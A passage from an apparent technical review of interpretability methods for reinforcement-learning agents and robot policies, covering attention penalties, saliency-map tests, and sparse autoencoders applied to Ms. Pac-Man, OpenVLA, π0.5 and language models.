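A project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, took a different approach in 2019. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues trained agents with an attention layer and added a penalty for spreading attention widely. If p is the share of attention at each position, the penalty is

λ × entropy, where entropy = −Σ p log p

The entropy is 1.39 when four positions share the attention equally and 0.17 when one has 97% and the others have 1% each. Training reduces the penalty together with the usual loss, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

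With λ at 0.0005, training was no slower than without the penalty in the games the researchers tested. In five of the six games, they could make the attention clearly more concentrated without harming the score. The result for the sixth, BeamRider, was inconclusive because no agent had learned to play it well when training stopped after 10 million frames. The researchers expected too strong a penalty to harm play by preventing agents from relating distant objects.

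They describe the result as sparse peaks in place of the "diffuse, population-encoded activity" of ordinary attention layers. In doing so, they treat a map over positions as if it were a code over units. The penalty controls how many positions pass information on, but the channels at each of those positions may still mix information about keys and locks.

Their program then draws a tree of features meant to show how parts of the image combine. It starts from one attention peak, goes back through the layers, and at each step selects the units that contributed most. The tree may be easy to read if each feature has its own unit. But if the features are spread over many units, following only the strongest few can leave out much of the information that produced the peak.

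### Sparse maps and sparse activity

A saliency map is sparse when the output depends on a small part of the input. Sparse activity inside the network can occur without a sparse map, and a sparse map can occur without sparse activity. For example, if a network's only active unit measures the average brightness of the screen, its saliency map would cover the whole screen. The output could also depend on a single pixel even when every unit in the network is active.

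The 2026 study of image resolution by Trumpp and colleagues includes both kinds of measurement. To measure the maps, they took the gradient of the log probability of an action with respect to each pixel. They scaled its size to run from 0 to 1, cutting off the most extreme values, and calculated the share of pixels below 0.1, which they call mask sparsity. They analysed the maps in Starpilot, a space shooter in which the agent must track small, fast projectiles.

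In the network that averages each channel's final map to one number, mask sparsity rose from about 0.72 with 64 by 64 pixel images to 0.82 with 112 by 112 pixel images. The maps concentrated on the agent, nearby enemies and projectiles. In the standard network, mask sparsity hardly changed on new levels. In both networks, maps for the estimate of future reward stayed broad at every resolution. The researchers think that small objects blur into the background at low resolution, and that an agent can locate them more precisely in sharper images.

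The share of the image above the threshold therefore fell from 28% to 18%. But the larger image has about three times as many pixels, so the number of pixels above the threshold roughly doubled, from about 1,150 to 2,260. The attention covers a smaller area of the scene in finer detail.

These figures do not show that the network's activity became sparser. On easy levels, the standard network was the one whose share of dormant units rose with resolution, so its activity may have become sparser by that measure while its maps in Starpilot stayed diffuse.

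### Stories that the tests did not support

Most saliency-map explanations of agents have gone untested. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty explained the agent's behaviour, for example by proposing that it had recognised a cue and was preparing for a new race. Only three came with any further experiment.

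The researchers then tested three such explanations themselves. They used a version of Atari games that lets an experimenter change the state of the game, such as the position of a wall, and then draws the screen as usual, so the images look like ones the game could produce. Images altered with a grey square or a blur do not.

The best-known explanation concerns Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps can show a bright spot at the tunnel, suggesting that the agent aims for it. If so, the spot should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, the spot weakened on the left and strengthened on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

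This result is evidence against the agent recognising tunnels wherever they are. It doesn't show whether the agent aims at the tunnels it usually makes, because the test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. Nikulin and colleagues suggest, from their attention maps alone, that one agent regards a completed tunnel as a good place to shoot and that another aims wherever it has already broken through. Moving the tunnel and recording the agent's shots would help to decide between these explanations.

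The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the agent's own character, so the agent might have been using the score to track its position in a memorised route. The researchers froze the displayed score, reset it repeatedly, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but gave little indication of whether it was guiding or misleading the agent.

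In the third test, enemies near the agent's character in Amidar seemed more salient than distant ones. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between distance and saliency across the five enemies, although saliency fell somewhat with distance for one of them (a correlation of −0.28). When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, no correlation was larger than 0.07 in either direction.

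Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow, so that an experiment can prove the statement wrong.

Dai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their robot arms. Even their improved perturbation maps did not always agree with measured performance. For example, the saliency of a distracting object did not reliably predict how much that object disrupted the agent. They had also chosen the perturbation method partly because its maps looked the most interpretable. This is risky, since a map that fits the researcher's expectations may look more interpretable than one that correctly shows something unexpected.

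### Tracking attention through training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to answer these criticisms by measuring maps instead of interpreting single pictures. Beylier, Selder and colleagues divided each image into labelled objects and added up the relevance of the pixels in each one. They averaged the results over a fixed set of 50 images and repeated the measurement throughout training. Because the images stayed the same, any change in relevance had to come from the network. They also compared agents under controlled conditions, tested the agents' behaviour and repeated the main results with gradient and perturbation maps.

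One study trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. Early in training, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved, relevance moved from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle. Later the algorithms diverged, and the bricks ended with about 60% of the relevance in agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN. They ended with only about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn action probabilities directly.

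The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above it, which involved a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is much better evidence than a map alone, because the experiment tested the map's prediction of which agents would fail and could have shown it to be wrong.

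The main results use the positive-only form of relevance propagation, whose maps depend on the code, so two algorithms could produce different maps by storing the same information differently. The colour test makes this an unlikely explanation for the difference in the bricks, which also appeared with the other saliency methods. The test does not show what the DQN agents use the bricks for. They might aim at particular bricks, or a change of colour might disturb the units that track the ball.

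A second experiment used a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned the agent nothing. The agents still gave this ball some attention. When an agent could reach only one of the two balls, it mostly went for the one with more relevance, but sometimes hit the worthless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences.

The third experiment is less convincing because it compares agents of very different skill. Each agent controlled a simulated arm and had to press the button that matched the colour on a screen, using vision and the arm's sensed position. Agents trained with buttons that moved by up to 10 centimetres attended more to the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the agents with fixed buttons had learned to rely too much on the arm's position. But the agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, compared with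 76.4 for the others.

The method also counts only objects that the researchers labelled beforehand. If an agent responds to the ball's speed, or to the ball's distance from the paddle, the measurements show only that the agent attends to the ball and the paddle.

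## Can a population code be rewritten as sparse features?

A sparse autoencoder can often approximate a layer's dense activity with a short list of active features. In some robot policies, researchers could label many of these features but none of the individual units. The approximation always discards part of the activity, and the agent sometimes depends on that part. For several purposes, a linear probe or the original channels work just as well as sparse features.

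### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two layers and learns from activity recorded in another network. The encoder turns the recorded numbers h into a set of features f, usually more numerous than the units, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Each feature has a direction d_i of length 1, and b and c are constants. Training minimises

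|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. The length of the directions matters because an autoencoder could avoid a penalty on feature size alone by making its features small and its directions long, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Training uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

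Suppose a layer with four units carries six features, and its activity is h = (2.6, 2.4, 0.5, 0.5), so all four units are active. The table shows how strongly h points in each feature's direction, and two ways of making those values sparse.

| Feature | Direction | h·d | With the penalty, λ = 0.2 | Two largest kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in view | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Goal on the left | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
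| Goal on the right | (−½, −½, ½, ½) | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enemy near | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall ahead | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path ahead clear | (−½, ½, ½, −½) | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Using all four positive values would reconstruct h perfectly, but the penalty would be 0.2 × 5.2 = 1.04. The best solution lowers each value by 0.1 and sets negative results to zero. Its reconstruction is (2.4, 2.4, 0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.96, for a total of 1.00. Two features remain active, but both are slightly too weak.

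The top-k variant avoids this shrinkage because it has no penalty and keeps only the k largest features. With k = 2, it reconstructs h as (2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5). A related variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others.

The top-k reconstruction leaves out (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) from h, the weak signal for the enemy and the wall. The squared length of this error is only 0.15% of that of h. But if the next layer computes 20 times the difference between the first two units, it gets 4 from the original activity and 0 from the reconstruction. An autoencoder's features therefore describe a layer completely only when the reconstruction error is zero. *RAVEL* (2024) includes this caveat about the method.

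### A Q-network and a rule-learning agent

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2024) applies the method to a small deep Q-network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. DuPlessie recorded the activations of the 512 units in the network's last hidden layer over 20,000 games, then trained a top-k autoencoder on them with 2,048 features and k = 50.

About 80% of the features never became active in 1,000 test games. Since 50 features are active on each frame, the remaining 400 or so must be active on about 12% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers features that are active on more than 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable, so the dead features probably made some of the live ones harder to label.

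Two of the rarer features were easy to label. Feature 55 is active on 1.05% of frames, when the player is moving left along the bottom of the screen. The features feed directly into the action values, so an observer can calculate each one's effect on the agent's choice. Feature 55 makes the agent more likely to go up or continue left, and less likely to turn back.

Feature 1410 is active when the player is losing its last life, at which point the game ignores the joystick. DuPlessie concludes that the network learned this concept although it brings no benefit. But a Q-network also has to predict future reward, and recognising that the game is over makes its predictions more accurate. DuPlessie discusses only these two features in detail and does not compare them with the network's own units.

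*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this more systematically, using a small transformer agent that has to sort nine objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts each shape, and the agent can learn which rule applies only from whether its moves are accepted or rejected. It usually tries one rule first and switches to the other if its first move is rejected.

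The researchers added a third term to the autoencoder's objective to reward features that predict the agent's scores for its possible actions. They then looked for features that indicated a particular shape or bucket with at least 80% precision. At least one such feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions that involved a given shape, and in all decisions that involved a given bucket.

The second result is weaker than it sounds because several features indicate each bucket, and their errors add up. When any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time. Some individual features were clearer, such as one that was active when the agent began an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1. That move succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent was guessing between two rules.

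These features track the agent's choices partly because the added term trained them to. Tan and colleagues also took the activity from just before the agent output its move, so the features may show a decision the agent has already made rather than how it decides. The researchers did not edit the features to see whether the moves would change.

### Features in robot policies

The largest policies tested this way are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA is a language model adapted to write each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. In π0.5, a vision-language backbone passes information to a separate network, the action expert, which outputs continuous movements for several steps at a time.

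Three studies looked for different kinds of features in these models. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that change at key moments of a movement, such as a grasp. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) looked for features that accompany success or failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) named features after the robot's state and its next movement. Most of the data came from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

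| Study | Policies | Main data | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0.5 | 50 attempts at every task in four LIBERO suites | 32,768 for 4,096 units in OpenVLA; as many features as units in π0.5 |
| Rogers and colleagues | OpenVLA | 500 attempts at ten tasks | 2,048 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0.5, LingBot-VLA | For OpenVLA, 30 tasks with 20 starting states each | Four times as many as units |

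Ahmed and colleagues had the strictest rule for labels. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature kept its label only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, including in episodes not used to choose the label. In OpenVLA, many features passed this test, even on a new task, but no single unit did.

The physical robot, controlled by π0.5, provides unusually direct evidence of a population code. No single unit in the backbone passed the rule for naming units, but a linear probe on the whole layer detected every concept on new attempts. The comparison is not quite even, because the probe did not have to pass that rule.

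However, some single units in the action experts of π0.5 and LingBot-VLA matched movements well enough to be named after them. These networks produce the movements, so some of their units may follow the output closely.

### Predicting success and failure

Rogers and colleagues checked the outcomes of the 30 attempts that activated each feature most strongly. For feature 480, 29 of the 30 attempts failed, and the robot typically hovered near an object without moving it. For feature 1578, 28 succeeded, and in these the robot was carrying an object to a basket. They had a vision-language model describe such features, then tested whether the descriptions could predict the features' activity in new clips. The descriptions scored 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.58 for descriptions assigned to the wrong clips.

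These features come from OpenVLA's first layer, averaged over the image. They may encode that the scene looks like a failure, rather than that the policy will fail. Some may also detect hard tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a feature for that task would predict failure well. Feature 480 is not just a task detector, because its 29 failures came from four tasks.

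Rewriting the activity as sparse features made little difference to how well researchers could predict failure. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one.

| What the detector had to predict | Original activity | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, ten tasks (Rogers and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| The same, while the robot could still recover | 0.65 | 0.71 |
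| OpenVLA, LIBERO Object (Ahmed and colleagues) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove task | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The margins of error overlap in the second row. In the fourth row, the detector with named features raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts, compared with 6% for the other detector. On the physical robot, neither of these detectors was reliably better than chance.

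The features are useful mainly because they show which concepts set off the alarm. In one failure, for example, the feature for closing the gripper was active, but no feature for a grasp or a lift ever was. They are less useful for identifying the type of failure. A language model that wrote explanations from the features gave the right type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

### Do the features control the robot?

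When Ahmed and colleagues held a single OpenVLA feature at a high value, the arm's motion matched the feature's name for 12 of 14 movements. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Other features and random directions had little effect.

The same test on π0.5 moved the arm the wrong way. Raising the feature for one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while raising random features gave 48%. Ordinary probes for the same decision also pointed the wrong way, so the autoencoder did not cause the reversal. An observer can read the next movement from this feature, but someone who used it to steer the robot without testing it first would move the arm opposite to the intended direction.

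Jin and colleagues silenced features instead. They changed only the part of the activity that the chosen feature accounts for, and left the reconstruction error in place:

h′ = h + (decoder output after the edit − decoder output before it)

In OpenVLA's last layer, silencing one of the features that changed most at key moments lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Silencing features chosen for high average activity lowered it only to about 64%, and silencing random ones had no clear effect. But silencing a feature from the first group lowered success nearly as much on tasks it had not been chosen for, so these features probably contribute to general arm control.

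Silencing a single feature in π0.5's backbone changed little, but silencing almost any highly ranked feature in its action expert made the robot fail. Milder edits were more informative. Multiplying one randomly chosen action-expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and multiplying another added 7.2 cm in a different task, with no failures.

Jin and colleagues also ran each policy on the autoencoder's reconstructions alone. In OpenVLA's layer 16, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance in the activity, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. They explain that a small error can change which of the 256 values OpenVLA selects, and that these errors build up until the arm stops moving. In π0.5, whose movements are continuous, the success rate stayed above 95% in every layer they tested.

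### What the features show about language models

Many agents now use a language model as their policy and act by writing text. Each layer of the model adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Single units have no special role in this total, so it is a natural place to look for features instead of interpreting units one by one.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on this running total halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the running total's variance. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others respond to errors in code or to deception. Changing the activity of some features changed the model's output in ways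 that matched what those features respond to.

About 12 million features, or 35% of the largest set, were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Anthropic has not published the layer's width, but it is almost certainly far smaller than 12 million. The result is consistent with superposition but does not prove it, because the researchers chose the number of features, and an autoencoder can split one quantity into many features.

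In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on activity pooled from a model with 1.5 billion weights before, during and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The autoencoder has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time. Because the features stayed fixed, the researchers could compare each one's average activity before and after reinforcement learning.

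Most of the change was in about ten features. Those that became more active respond to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Those that became less active respond to things such as the objects and units in a problem. The researchers then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model:

| Model | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format | Required format used |
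|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before, with the features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Adding the features reproduced the effect of training, within the margins of error, but most of that effect was on the format of the answers. Longer training did improve the mathematics, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when correct answers in any format were counted. Another set of features seems necessary for arithmetic, since removing it lowered accuracy on one test from 35.8% to 24.2%. But activating that set in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had added.

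The autoencoder left about half of the variance unexplained, so training may also have changed things that the autoencoder's features do not capture. The finding that a few features can reproduce the change in format is therefore better supported than the claim that little else changed.

Neither study shows that an observer can read an agent's next decision from such features. A feature for the start of a new step doesn't indicate what that step will be. Templeton and colleagues warn that a model may represent lying without being about to lie. To predict whether an agent will delete a file, an observer would need a feature that becomes active before the agent writes the command and stays inactive when the agent only reads or writes about deleting files. The closest evidence is OpenVLA's features for the next movement, because OpenVLA is itself a language model, but its choices are much simpler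 than such an agent's.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

Two autoencoders trained on the same activity can find different features. Ahmed and colleagues trained two on OpenVLA from different random starts, and 81% to 83% of the named features appeared in both. The features differ more between types of autoencoder. Du and colleagues compared the directions of the most strengthened features across sparse autoencoder types and found an average similarity of about 0.30, where 1 is identical and random directions score about 0.05. Researchers can reduce the problem by relying only on features that reappear in a second run. Using one autoencoder for all versions of a model, as Du and colleagues did, makes the versions comparable but does not show that another autoencoder would lead to the same conclusions.

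Choosing the better of two autoencoders is also difficult. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six tests from a standard suite for language models. Two measure whether removing certain features has only the intended effect on a probe. At one setting, scores on both fell as the autoencoders were trained longer, which would mean that untrained ones are better. When Chanin compared four similar designs using three random starts, a different design scored highest each time on several of the tests.

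Reconstruction error distinguished the autoencoders more clearly than any of the tests, including the most reliable one, which used 113 classification tasks. But OpenVLA failed when run on reconstructions that explained 99.9% of the variance, so a reconstruction with low error can still lack something important. Researchers can check this better with agents than with text, because they can run the agent on the reconstructions and see whether it still performs its task.

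Simple probes are a strong alternative. They detected every concept on the physical robot, and detectors using the original activity predicted failure about as well as those using features. The usual reply is that a probe can detect only what the researcher already thought of, whereas an autoencoder can reveal something unexpected, such as the Ms. Pac-Man feature for losing the last life. This reply doesn't much help Ahmed and colleagues, who chose their concepts in advance and could have trained a probe for each one. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) also argues that separate probes don't give researchers a common set of features for comparing robot policies.

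The method may impose sparsity on a quantity that is not sparse, and this is the hardest objection to answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the reconstruction term stops the encoder from producing sparse labels that do not preserve the original activity. This rules out arbitrary labels, but not all misleading ones. Suppose that two units carry the cosine and sine of a heading, and that an autoencoder with k = 1 has 36 directions, ten degrees apart. For any heading, it activates a single feature and loses at most 0.8% of the squared length. Each feature has a clear label, such as "about 30 degrees", but the division into sectors comes from the autoencoder rather than the network.

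An observer can still read the heading to within five degrees from such features, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network itself uses a local code. Training autoencoders of different sizes can expose this mistake, because the sectors would become narrower with every increase in the number of features.

### When to rewrite and when to use the channels

An autoencoder adds little when single channels already have clear meanings, as in the Sokoban network. It also can't separate quantities that the network represents the same way, as the Heist agent seems to do with its targets.

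A researcher who has labels for a quantity rarely needs an autoencoder, because the simplest way to read that quantity is usually from the best single unit or with a linear probe.

An autoencoder is more useful when no single unit has a clear meaning and the researcher either does not know what the layer represents or wants to follow many quantities at once. Single units in OpenVLA's middle layers have no clear meaning, but the reconstructions of those layers failed completely. Features from such a layer can accurately represent the concepts they are labeled with and still omit something the robot needs to act.
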